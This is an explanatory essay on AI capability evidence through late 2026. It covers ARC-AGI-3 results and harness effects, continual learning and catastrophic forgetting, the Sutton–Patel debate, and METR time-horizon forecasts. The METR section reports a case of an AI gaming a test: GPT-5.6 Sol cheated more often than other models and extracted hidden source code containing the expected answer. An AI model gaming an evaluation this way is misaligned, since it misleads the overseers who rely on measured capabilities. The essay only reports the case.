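In May, ARC Prize reviewed 160 recordings of two newer models, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, which scored 0.43% and 0.18%. For *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, its staff wrote a correct strategy for each public game, used AI tools to compare it with the models' reasoning, and checked the findings by hand. The most common failure was learning what an action did without learning the rule it belonged to. In the bucket game, Opus had identified by its fourth move the key that turned the bucket, and by its sixth, another key had dipped the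 bucket in paint. Opus never combined the two actions into a plan to turn the bucket the right way before dipping it, and it scored zero.

The models also mistook the games for ones they already knew. GPT-5.5 treated a game about combinations of keys as Breakout, in which the player knocks out bricks with a bouncing ball. In other cases, the models mistook a game for Tetris, Frogger or Pong and wasted moves on actions that would have made sense in those games.

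The third failure was finishing a level without understanding it. Opus completed the first level of one game in 37 moves while working from the wrong theory that a click teleported its character. That mistake didn't prevent it from finishing the first level, but the second required matching shapes and pushing, and Opus kept using its theory and never recovered. Mitchell's group had found the same problem in grid puzzles, where a wrong rule sometimes gives the right answer.

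Opus tended to settle on a theory early, often the wrong one. GPT-5.5 was better at identifying the right idea but worse at sticking to it. In a game about mirrored movement, it identified the mirror effect, then went on to consider Tetris, Frogger, Pong and the Tower of Hanoi.

In May 2026, premise 2 looked strong because the models could easily link a key to its effect but did not work out the general rule. Part of their difficulty, however, turned out to have a more mundane cause.

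### What the harness threw away

OpenAI's next model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 7.8% on the semi-private games in July. The score puzzled OpenAI because Sol had solved long-standing problems in mathematics. The company looked at recordings of Sol's attempts and found that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. Sol could see only its past moves and some brief notes, so it had to interpret the game from scratch each time.

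The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation reached 175,000 characters. One screen has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell the conversation could hold only about 42 screens. People need about 50 moves to finish some single levels.

OpenAI changed two settings, but not the model's weights, so that Sol kept its reasoning and condensed long conversations instead of losing the oldest part. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced a sixth as much output.

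This makes the May analysis harder to interpret. A model that lost its reasoning after every move might well keep reopening settled questions, as GPT-5.5 did. The harness explains Opus 4.7's results less convincingly, because that model held on to a wrong theory for too long. Even with the new settings, Sol did worse than OpenAI's estimate for the average human tester.

### Astra's results

GPT-6 Astra came out on September 3, 2026. ARC Prize tested it on the semi-private games in two harnesses, at six reasoning levels. In the standard harness, a model keeps only the notes it writes. The other, which ARC Prize calls the Provider Adapter, uses OpenAI's two settings.

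| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The amount of reasoning Astra did affected its performance a great deal in the standard harness but hardly at all with the adapter. In the standard harness, Astra did better with no private reasoning than with a little, perhaps because it then did more of its reasoning in its replies, which that harness keeps.

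Astra beat the human baseline on 96% of levels in the adapter run at maximum effort, using 51.7% fewer moves per level on average. The run cost about $315 per game. Because the baseline is a median, a typical person who completes a level beats it only about half the time, so Astra was well ahead of typical successful players.

ARC Prize found that leading models tend either to misunderstand a game or to play it about as efficiently as people do. It had expected models to keep needing many more moves than people, even in games the models could finish. If the finding is right, the difficulty lies in working out the rules rather than applying them.

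### What Astra's notes look like

Astra kept its notes in a shorthand that it made up as it played. The first three notes in this table come from the game s5i5, which has a rotating hub and colored parts that change length. The numbers 8, 9, 10 and 14 seem to be color codes. The last note is from another game, in which the player moves around and carries things.

| Astra's note | Likely meaning |
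|---|---|
| `L8: hub q2 (8↓). Lengths: 14=1…` | This is level 8. The hub is in rotation position 2, with part 8 pointing down. Part 14 has length 1. |
| `9−=(39,4), rotate=(49,18), 14+=(59,11)` | Click on cell (39,4) to shorten part 9, on (49,18) to rotate, and on (59,11) to lengthen part 14. |
| `extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1` | Lengthen part 8 to 3, pull part 10 back to 2, then shorten part 8 to 1. |
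| `Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west` | On turn 5 the player is at (24,20), carrying nothing and facing west. |

ARC Prize describes these notes as a symbolic world model, an explicit description of a game's objects and rules that Astra uses to predict what its moves will do. The third note shows the skill that Opus 4.7 lacked in the bucket game. Astra knew what each control did and combined several in sequence to reach a goal. The note also has something like variables, since "extend" takes any part and any length.

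However, the notes ARC Prize published mostly record where things are and what to do next. They only imply the general rule that each control changes the length of its own part. They also don't fully show how Astra chose its moves, because ARC Prize can't see the private reasoning that the adapter preserves, and a model's stated rule can differ from whatever produced its answer.

### How much of the score belongs to the harness

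OpenAI's launch announcement put Astra's 99.9% next to Sol's 7.8%. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, objected that these were different tests, because Sol's score came from the standard harness. A fairer comparison keeps the type of harness the same:

| Harness | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 7.8% (semi-private games) | 62.7% (semi-private games) |
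| Reasoning preserved, long conversations compacted | 38.3% (public games) | 99.9% (semi-private games) |

Constantin is right about the comparison, but the title overstates the result. With the same two settings, Sol scored only 38.3%, and on easier games. In the standard harness, Astra scored eight times as high as Sol. The 99.9% score required both the model and the harness.

It is less clear which harness gives the fairer comparison with people. The adapter seems closer to the human test, because the testers remembered what they had been thinking a moment earlier. The standard harness treats every company's model alike, and a model that can predict it will forget things can write them down. This means the harness also measures how well a model takes notes. ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games under those conditions. But no tester had to play that way,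 and someone who did might also have scored well below 100%.

The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Chollet had already set out what he considered fair in response to OpenAI's July experiment with Sol. He ruled out harnesses "custom-made to solve the benchmark" or containing knowledge of its format. He accepted general settings available to any customer, as long as testers report the settings and the cost, though he acknowledged that this could put different companies' models on an unequal footing. Astra's 99.9% is legitimate by this standard. Chollet also reviewed ARC Prize's analysis of Astra before publication.

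In the spring, ARC Prize had planned to keep all harnesses off its official leaderboard because tailored harnesses had worked on some games and not on others. With a harness from researchers at Duke University, Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game and stayed at 0% on another. The adapter doesn't follow this pattern, since it could score 99.9% only by working on nearly every game. ARC Prize now reports results from both types of harness.

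### Whether Astra had practiced on similar games

A more serious doubt is that a developer could generate thousands of games in the style of ARC-AGI-3 and train a model on them, as the technical paper warned in April. OpenAI states in a footnote that its two changes to the harness "do not specifically target ARC-AGI-3", but that statement does not cover the model's training.

There are some grounds for suspecting that models' training has covered this test. OpenAI's best score in the standard harness rose from 0.43% to 62.7% in about four months, and games are well suited to reinforcement learning. ARC Prize believes that models' training already covered its two earlier tests. It also accepts a small risk that the semi-private games will leak, because a company's servers receive each game its model plays.

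On the other hand, the rise was less sudden than it looks, because Sol could already do more than its scores with the standard harness showed. Sol also did well at games outside the test, such as a randomized challenge it beat in Slay the Spire 2, a game released after its training data ended. And people designed the private games by hand, with mechanics that mostly do not appear in the public ones. General progress seems likely to explain much of the improvement, but nobody outside OpenAI can say how much without details of Astra's training.

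Even if Astra had practiced on similar games, the result would still be meaningful, because Astra had to discover the rules of each private game during play. Lake and Baroni's network likewise practiced on many small languages and still had to work out each new one from examples. But Chollet's definition is about learning any skill efficiently. If Astra is this quick only at games on colored grids, because it has played thousands of them, then it has just acquired one more skill. Testing it on unfamiliar tasks of a completely different type would help to show whether it can learn other skills as efficiently.

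### Learning, symbols or both

In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, written on the day of the launch, Gary Marcus (2026) called it "extraordinarily vindicating" that an OpenAI product builds and uses symbolic world models, which he had recommended for nearly a decade. He said the key unknown was how robust this ability is. He considered success on the test impressive but not proof of AGI, and expected many problems with open-ended real-world tasks. He also complained that outsiders knew little about how Astra works, and described his reaction as very tentative.

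The result supports part of Marcus's argument about symbols. Astra described the games in explicit symbols, and ARC Prize thought its notes stood out for their precision. But the result doesn't support his argument that a system needs built-in machinery for symbols. For the runs in the table, ARC Prize gave Astra no separate program for handling symbols. The network wrote its notation as text and read it back. As far as outsiders can tell, it learned to do this in training, which fits the view that rules emerge from learning.

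Systems that are more clearly hybrids have also done well. In another harness, ARC Prize let Astra write and run code. In a maze game with guards, Astra began with a program for finding its way, then added programs for combat, for predicting the guards' patrols, and for checking its predictions against what happened.

Sol's scores are the most striking evidence that writing rules down helps. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, by Zeng, Wang and colleagues, describes a harness from July 2026 in which the model has to write each game's rules as a program, test the program against everything it has seen, and use it to plan. Sol scored 95.35% on the public games with this harness, against 13.3% in the official one and 38.3% with OpenAI's settings. Two Anthropic models together reached about 99%. Zeng and colleagues built the harness for this test, which breaks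 Chollet's rule. They also reran low-scoring games at a stronger setting or with a stronger model and kept the better result. Even so, Sol could evidently find the rules of most public games when the harness made it state and check them.

Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, used a similar method with an open-weight model that ran on one graphics card without internet access. The system tests its guesses about a game with short bursts of moves. It saves confirmed rules, rejected guesses and useful scripts in files, and does not update its weights on the test games. It scored 75.56% on the contest's public leaderboard, which Frieder attributes to many design and training choices working together.

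Symbolic systems without neural networks score far below the best entries. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* describes one such system, which Case and Danger built to search for short rules. It scored 13.33% on the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, taking about 30 seconds per puzzle on an ordinary processor. It scored 31.53% on the contest leaderboard when combined with the neural network that had won the 2025 contest with 24%. Adding symbolic search seems to have helped, but the winning entry in 2026 scored 91.25%.

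Overall, the results favor learned networks that write explicit rules, in notes or in code, whether or not one calls them hybrids. Current AI can form rules from limited experience within a session, at least in games with fixed rules, so premise 2 is false for those games.

### Later models and the next test

ARC Prize released its results for 2026 on December 4. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, gives these scores for newer models on ARC-AGI-3:

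| Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 81.2% | not given |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google DeepMind) | 49.8% | 97.5% |

Astra's result was therefore not unique to one company's model. The standard harness still leaves room for improvement, and the large gaps between the columns suggest that the remaining difficulty lies more in keeping track of what the model has learned than in finding rules.

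The AI company Tufa Labs won the contest's ARC-AGI-3 track with a score of 72.56%. The score is useful evidence about leaks because contest entries run offline on games that the large AI companies have not been able to see. But the entrants designed their systems for this type of game, so the score doesn't show how well such systems would handle something completely different. ARC Prize's $700,000 grand prize for ARC-AGI-3 remains unclaimed.

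ARC Prize had said from the start that a near-perfect score would not prove that a system was AGI. Its next test, ARC-AGI-4, is due in the first quarter of 2027 and will focus on what the organizers call the invention gap, using tasks that require new ideas rather than known ones. Its value as a test of human-level AI will depend on how difficult the organizers make it. Ordinary people had to be able to finish every game in ARC-AGI-3. If the new tasks are too hard for most people, an AI could fail them and still match most people at most things.

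## Whether deployed models keep what they learn from experience

Astra can work out the rules of an unfamiliar game, but afterwards it keeps only what its harness has saved. A new employee, by contrast, is more useful in the sixth month than in the first, mainly because of what they learned in between. A reader can therefore accept Astra's results and still object that deployed models do not keep what they learn.

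### Four places to put a correction

Suppose a small firm uses an AI assistant to write invoices. The bookkeeper tells it to put the purchase-order number on the first line, because one large customer's software rejects invoices with it anywhere else. The assistant fixes the invoice, but whether it gets next month's right depends on where the correction was stored, if anywhere.

At first, the correction is in the context window, the text that the model can process at once. The assistant has the bookkeeper's exact words, including the reason, so it can handle cases the bookkeeper didn't mention, such as a credit note to the same customer. All this disappears when the session ends. If a session outgrows the window, the harness has to drop or summarize the oldest part even sooner.

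The assistant could instead save a note in a file that it reads at the start of every session. The note lasts as long as the file does, and the bookkeeper can check it. But the assistant has to decide what to write down. If it writes only "purchase-order number on first line", the note omits the reason, and the assistant may put the number on the first line even for a customer who wants it at the bottom.

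With retrieval, the software stores all past conversations and invoices and searches them when a new request arrives. This preserves the original wording, but the assistant receives only what the search finds. A search based on the request "bill Halden for March" might not find an old conversation about purchase-order numbers.

Finally, someone could train the model further on corrected invoices, which would change its weights. The assistant would then need no reminder, and the new behavior could combine with its other skills, as it would in a person. However, one correction is very little to train on, and nobody can read it in the weights or delete it from them. If other firms use the same model, the customer's private details might reach them. Training can also damage what the model learned earlier.

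### Why new training erases old skills

Researchers call this damage catastrophic forgetting. It happens because ordinary training reduces the error on the current examples and takes no account of any others. A network with two inputs is enough to show it:

$$y = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$$

Suppose the network has learned to output 1 for the input (1, 1), using the weights $w_1 = 1$ and $w_2 = 0$. A new example requires an output of 1 for the input (0, 1). Because the first number in this input is 0, training doesn't change $w_1$ and only raises $w_2$ to 1. The network now gets the new example right but outputs 2 for (1, 1). The weights $w_1 = 0$ and $w_2 = 1$ would get both right, but training on the new example doesn't lower $w_1$.

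The simplest remedy is replay, which mixes old examples into the new training. Here, training on both examples together brings the weights to 0 and 1. But someone has to keep the old data, or generate a substitute, and go on training with it.

Another method lets the developer discard the old data but penalizes changes to weights that mattered for the old task. If $w_i^*$ is a weight's old value and $F_i$ measures its importance, training minimizes

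$$E_{\text{new}} + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(w_i - w_i^*)^2$$

The penalty can also hinder learning. In the example, both weights mattered equally to the old answer. If $\lambda$ and both values of $F_i$ are 1, and $E_{\text{new}}$ is half the squared error, training stops at $w_1 = 1$ and $w_2 = 0.5$. The network then outputs 1.5 for the old input and 0.5 for the new one, each off by 0.5.

Developers can also freeze the existing weights and train a small add-on for each task or customer. The model keeps its old skills whenever the add-on is off, but the system needs a way to determine when to switch it on, and one customer's add-on doesn't help other customers.

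Similar methods already work in some narrow settings. In *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing*, Feuerriegel (2026) tested continual learning on five years of data from Bosch. The models had to learn new product configurations, 25 in all, without getting worse at the older ones still in production. On several indicators, costs were more than 40% lower than with the alternatives, which included simply training further on the new data and building a separate model for each configuration. But every configuration posed the same kind of problem, whereas a general assistant has thousands of unrelated skills to protect.

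Language models can lose much of what they know when they are trained on new information. In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025), Jessy Lin and colleagues taught a model new facts and then retested it on general-knowledge questions. Its score fell by 89% after ordinary training and by 71% when they trained only a small add-on. It fell by 11% when they changed only the parts of a special memory layer that were most specific to the new facts. This is encouraging, though learning a job is much harder than learning a list of facts.

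Rich Sutton is more confident. According to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he considers catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backprop, an algorithm he helped develop. The algorithm regularly resets a few little-used units, mainly to stop networks from gradually losing the ability to learn anything new during long training, which is a separate problem from forgetting. The published tests of continual backprop used networks far smaller than today's language models.

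### Patel's argument about timelines

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) used this weakness in an argument about when human-level AI will arrive. He had spent over a hundred hours trying to get language models to tidy transcripts, choose clips and help write essays. He rated them five out of ten at such tasks and could not get them to improve the way his human editors had. When he wrote an essay with a model, its suggestions were bad at first but became good after he rewrote a few paragraphs himself. By the end of the session, the model had lost everything it had learned about his taste.

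Patel compared this to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away at the first mistake and giving the next student written notes on what went wrong. However good the notes became, nobody would learn to play. He had seen the same problem with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, which summarizes long sessions. It often undid improvements that had taken a lot of work, because the summary left out the reasons for them.

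Patel concluded that if AI progress stopped in 2025, less than 25% of white-collar employment would go away. Trenton Bricken, a researcher at Anthropic, had told him that even then white-collar work would be automated within five years, because companies could easily collect training data for each task. Patel replied that models would do many of the subtasks but could not build up context as an employee does. He gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn on the job as easily and quickly as a person in any white-collar role.

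In December 2025 Patel predicted that AI companies would release something they called continual learning within a year, and that reaching the human level might take another 5 to 10 years. Those dates were an argument against human-level AI in 2027 or 2028, but they give little support to premise 3, that the remedy is more than a decade away. He has since shortened his timeline. Patel also thought progress could be very fast once models learned on the job, because copies of one model could do every job in the economy and pool what they learned.

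One of the people behind AI 2027, a scenario of very rapid AI progress, replied that the two of them seriously disagreed only about continual learning, and gave it a 50% chance of arriving by the end of 2028. On this view, AI will first become better than people at programming, and research will then speed up so much that an advance otherwise due in 2032 arrives the same year. Continual learning might start crudely, with developers training models on recent work every week and later every day. The forecast assumes that AI can do most AI research without first learning on the job, which is plausible for programming but less obvious for deciding what to study.

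### Sutton's objection and the "era of experience"

Sutton thinks language models learn from the wrong thing. In *Richard Sutton*, a September 2025 interview with Patel, he said that they learn what a person would say in a given situation, whereas an animal learns what will happen if it acts. The animal can then see from what happens whether it was right. Sutton argued that a language model gets no such feedback on what the right thing to say in a conversation was, because it has no goal that its words could help or harm.

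Sutton also thinks that no training in advance could be enough. His "big world hypothesis" is that the world is far too large for a developer to put all of it into a model. A worker, for example, has to learn about particular clients and colleagues on the job. The kind of system Sutton wants would not need a file of notes about invoices, because what it learned would go straight into its weights.

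Sutton had already set out an alternative with David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo. Silver and Sutton (2025) predict in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* that AI will soon learn mostly from the results of its own actions. Such a system would have one continuous stream of experience lasting months or years, instead of separate conversations. It would act through software and instruments as well as in words, and plan by predicting the effects of its actions.

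The system's rewards would also come from results. If an expert grades a cake recipe just by reading it, the system can learn only what experts already approve of, but if people bake the cake and report how it tasted, it can discover recipes that the expert would have rejected. For someone who wants to get fit, the reward might combine heart rate, sleep and steps, and the mixture would change over time depending on the person's satisfaction.

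Silver and Sutton's main example is AlphaProof, which won a medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It started with about 100,000 formal proofs based on human work, then generated 100 million more by trial and error using proof-checking software. This shows how far experience can take a system beyond its human examples. But because AlphaProof started with those examples, it fits the view that imitation is a useful first stage at least as well as it fits Sutton's view.

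Both men have since started companies to pursue the idea. Sequoia Capital's *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence* says that Silver's company uses reinforcement learning without pretraining or human data. Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed founded Oak Lab, which aims to build agents that never stop learning. Neither man's position implies long timelines. In 2025 they wrote that the shift to learning from experience was imminent and that existing technology, with the right algorithms, was already a strong enough foundation for it.

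### Do language models already learn from experience?

Patel disagreed with Sutton about the starting point, arguing in the interview that imitation gets a model to succeed sometimes, which gives reinforcement learning something to reward. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview* (2025), he compared human data to fossil fuels, which will run out but have not been a dead end for civilization. He expected language models to reach AGI first and then build successors closer to Sutton's vision.

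By 2025, developers were also training language models with reinforcement learning, for example on mathematics problems, so the claim that these models only imitate people was already out of date. Sutton replied that mathematics is a special case because a system can compute the consequences of its assumptions, but must observe the physical world to learn about it.

His stronger claim was that language models don't change in response to events. "They will not be surprised by what happens next," he told Patel. Astra is a counterexample, at least within a session, because in its games it had to press keys to find out what they did and change its plans accordingly. In a footnote to their paper, Silver and Sutton count this kind of adaptation in context as learning from experience. By that definition Astra learns from experience, but only until the game ends.

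Another reply to Patel's June essay defended reinforcement learning as a model of how people learn at work. It said that people adjust after a colleague tells them, or they judge for themselves, that something went well or badly. AI judged its own work less reliably than people and learned less from each attempt, the reply said, but these were differences of degree and AI was improving at both. It suggested that a little extra training would probably make AI good at Patel's podcast tasks, and that most useful tasks had some other bottleneck.

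Patel (2025) answered in *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* that people do not practice in advance on every program they might use. AI companies were paying for practice environments to teach models to use web browsers and Excel. He argued that this training was pointless if models would soon learn on the job, and that AGI was not imminent if they would not.

That leaves out a third possibility, which is that AI companies train models in common skills such as using Excel. Every copy of a model benefits from one round of practice, so the practice may be worth paying for even if the model needs a thousand times as much of it as a person would. Such practice might eventually cover most of what the members of an occupation have in common. It cannot cover the rule about purchase-order numbers, because no AI company knows that rule. The disagreement is about how much of a job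 consists of such local knowledge, and whether it can be conveyed in written notes.

Written notes may be able to hold much of what a deployed model learns. A comment on *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Richard Sutton* points out that a whole system can learn continually even if the language model inside it never changes. A rule about invoices and the reason for it fit in one sentence, but instructions for playing the saxophone do not. An editor's sense of what an audience will enjoy is probably somewhere in between.

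### A test of contexts, notes and retrieval

*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) measured how well these substitutes work. The benchmark has six long tasks, each made up of 12 to 120 smaller problems that share something a system can discover only by working on them.

One task is much like the invoice example. The system answers 40 questions about a database of product reviews with obscure names and inconsistent formats. For example, prices are in cents for electronics and in dollars for everything else. The system can make up to 15 queries per question and earns more for using fewer. Halfway through, the tables get new names and some columns change format, so part of what the system has learned becomes wrong.

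Each system did every task in two ways, once carrying its experience forward and once starting fresh on each problem. If its average reward was $\bar r_{\text{kept}}$ with experience and $\bar r_{\text{fresh}}$ without, and the maximum was $r_{\max}$, its gain was

$$g = \frac{\bar r_{\text{kept}} - \bar r_{\text{fresh}}}{r_{\max} - \bar r_{\text{fresh}}}$$

A system that scored 40 points out of 100 when starting fresh and 55 with experience would have a gain of 25%, because it earned 15 of the 60 points it had missed. Measuring gain this way prevents a strong model from looking like a good learner just because it started with a high score. The table gives the results for seven of the 12 systems.

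| How the system kept its experience | Model | Gain | Cost of a full run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole history in the context window | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4% | $30.40 |
| Whole history in the context window | GPT-5.4 | 20.1% | $18.40 |
| Claude Code, which summarizes long histories | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9% | $38.60 |
| Notes that the model keeps updating | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.2% | $31.50 |
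| Notes that the model keeps updating | GPT-5.4 | 7.8% | $14.30 |
| Retrieval of the ten most relevant memories (Mem0) | GPT-5.4 | 20.2% | $18.30 |
| "Playbook" updated after each problem (ACE) | GPT-5.4 | 8.6% | $62.80 |

A common failure was sticking to an early mistake, even after feedback showed that the answers were wrong. The best system, Sonnet 4.6 with its whole history, learned quickly on some tasks, such as forecasting furniture sales, where it had improved by the third problem. But it learned almost nothing from playing poker against an opponent with a fixed, exploitable strategy, or from a series of clinical studies.

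Asawa and colleagues conclude that keeping the whole history works better than special memory systems. The evidence is mixed. Notes clearly did worse with both models, but for GPT-5.4, retrieval did as well as the whole history, and the margins of error were wide. The tasks were also fairly short. Five years of work at a firm would not fit into a context window, so a model would have to rely more on notes or retrieval there. When conditions changed, notes were the best way for Sonnet to carry over what it already knew, although it took in new information more slowly with them.

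Three gaps limit what these results can show. There is no human score yet, so the best system's gain of 25.4% can't be compared with what a person would gain. Snorkel AI says on its public leaderboard, *Continual Learning Bench*, that work on a human baseline is under way for some of the tasks. In late November 2026, the leaderboard still listed only models released by April. These predate Astra, which did far better on ARC-AGI-3 when its harness preserved its reasoning. Finally, none of the systems changed its weights.

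### What AI companies offer, and what is left of the objection

Newer models seem to make better use of notes. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it reported an experiment in which the model played the card game Slay the Spire and could save files to read later. The files improved Fable 5's performance three times as much as they improved that of an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic gave no scores, so the size of the improvement is unknown. Still, the result suggests that earlier models' trouble with notes came partly from how they used them, and not only from the limits of notes.

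Customers' corrections may not reach the weights even if the technical problems are solved. According to the same announcement, Anthropic keeps business customers' data from Fable 5 for 30 days for safety purposes and promises not to train new models on it. Many firms would insist on such a promise. The bookkeeper's correction therefore stays in a file or a database, unless the firm pays for a model of its own. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), published in November, highlights improvements in areas like coding, reasoning and vision.

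Deployed models no longer have to start from nothing each time. A current assistant with a well-kept file of notes would very probably get next month's invoice right. But the objection still holds in a narrower form. In ordinary use, the leading models do not build up skill in their weights from one day to the next, and text has been a poor substitute on some tasks where the lesson was hard to find or state.

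A system that had to relearn a skill every day would hardly meet ARC Prize's definition of AGI. With broad training and good notes, it might still meet LEAP's definition, provided that most jobs do not depend on knowledge nobody can write down. The objection is weaker on timing, because methods for changing weights without much forgetting already work on a small scale, and neither Patel nor Sutton has given a reason to expect that scaling them up will take more than ten years.

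## Forecasts drawn from trends in AI performance

Some forecasters measure what AI can do, plot the results against time and extend the line, without considering how AI learns. A trend that has held through several changes in how developers build models may well hold through the next one, including whatever change solves continual learning. The best-known measure is METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate. Task length is the time a skilled person needs, not the time the model takes.

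### How METR measures a time horizon

Kwa and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced the method. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the current version, which has three steps:

1. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do each task as fast as they can. The task's length $t$ is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person takes one hour and another takes four, the length is two hours.
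2. The model tries each task about six times. A program scores the results, and staff look for runs in which the model cheated.
3. METR fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the logarithm of the task's length.

The curve has the form

$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\,b}}$$

where $b$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When $t = h$, the chance is exactly one half, so $h$ is the 50% time horizon. Suppose $h$ is four hours and $b$ is 1. The model then has an 80% chance on a one-hour task and a 33% chance on an eight-hour one, so its 80% horizon is one hour. Its 99% horizon would be under two and a half minutes. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would take many more tasks, and very short ones.

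A model with a horizon of two hours can still fail at many tasks that people finish in two hours. METR originally put the horizon of GPT-5, a model from August 2025, at about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. The people METR times also lack background knowledge of the task, so a two-hour task is one that would take a new hire two hours and someone who knew the project less time.

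METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives these 50% horizons:

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours 1 minute |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes |

The horizon doubled about every 196 days when measured from 2019, every 131 days from 2023 and every 89 days from 2024. These numbers depend on the choice of tasks. GPT-5's estimated horizon was more than an hour longer on METR's new set of tasks than on the old one.

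Since then, the models have become almost too capable for the test to measure. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take people eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those and used estimates for the rest. When it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The next month, METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol and found that the result depended heavily on how it treated cheating. It detected cheating more often in Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

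METR responded in November with tasks that take people far longer and tasks that are more open-ended. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents the results. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities are still improving exponentially, but models are weaker at work that requires judgment.

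### From a trend to a date

If a model's horizon is $h_0$ today and doubles every $d$ days, the time until it reaches a length $H$ is

$$T = d\,\log_2\frac{H}{h_0}$$

A month of full-time work is about 160 hours, which is 30 times Opus 4.5's horizon, or 4.9 doublings away. At the fastest of METR's three rates, the horizon would reach a month 437 days after that model's release, and at the slowest, 962 days after. The second row of the table requires 80% success, which adds two doublings, assuming $b$ is 1 as in the earlier example.

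| A month-long task at | Doubling every 89 days | Doubling every 196 days |
|---|---|---|
| 50% success | February 2027 | July 2028 |
| 80% success | August 2027 | August 2029 |

The starting point is also uncertain. The confidence interval for Opus 4.5 runs from under three hours to over twelve, a difference of about two doublings. Two doublings take six months at the fast rate and more than a year at the slow one.

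*METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on the January figures, argues that the fast rate is temporary. Developers had recently been shifting much more of their computing power to reinforcement learning. A company that raises reinforcement learning's share of its computing power from 1% to 50% gets a 50-fold increase in that use, but only once. After that, reinforcement learning can grow only about as fast as total computing power. The commentary forecasts a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, but still gives a median of three years to AGI.

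All the dates in the table are within ten years, but an AI with a month-long horizon would not be human-level. METR's main tasks are self-contained, have clear success criteria and seldom involve other people. METR says that even an eight-hour horizon would not mean that AI could automate all jobs, partly because most jobs consist of messier work.

### How AI could speed up AI research

A straight extrapolation assumes that people keep doing the research at the same pace. AI that can do the research itself would break that assumption. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* mentions economic models in which automated research compresses many years of progress into months.

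The size of the effect depends on whether faster progress speeds up research further. If AI doubles the pace of research once, ten years' worth of progress at the old pace takes five years. If the pace also doubles again after each year's worth of progress, the first year's worth takes six months, the second takes three, and all ten take just under one year.

The pace will not double like this if some part of the work resists automation. METR's Thomas Kwa made this point about programming at Anthropic, in an analysis with which some of his colleagues disagree. If a fraction $f$ of the work is coding, and AI makes coding $c$ times faster, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

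$$S = \frac{1}{(1-f) + f/c}$$

When coding is half the work, making it eight times faster speeds up the whole job by only 1.8 times, and even instant coding could at most double the pace. Researchers may partly avoid this limit by changing how they work, for example by running many more experiments and thinking less about each one.

AI companies are trying to automate the rest of the job. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI announced that it had an automated "research intern", able to do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. OpenAI added that people still set its research priorities, and that overall progress probably won't rise as fast as the amount of code and the number of experiments.

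### What METR found at Anthropic

The best outside evidence on the size of this effect is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarizes the figures.

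The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025 the score has risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. The figure is 1.4 when models from all developers are included. METR suggests this figure may be lower because the earlier scores for Anthropic's models were too low, or because those models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

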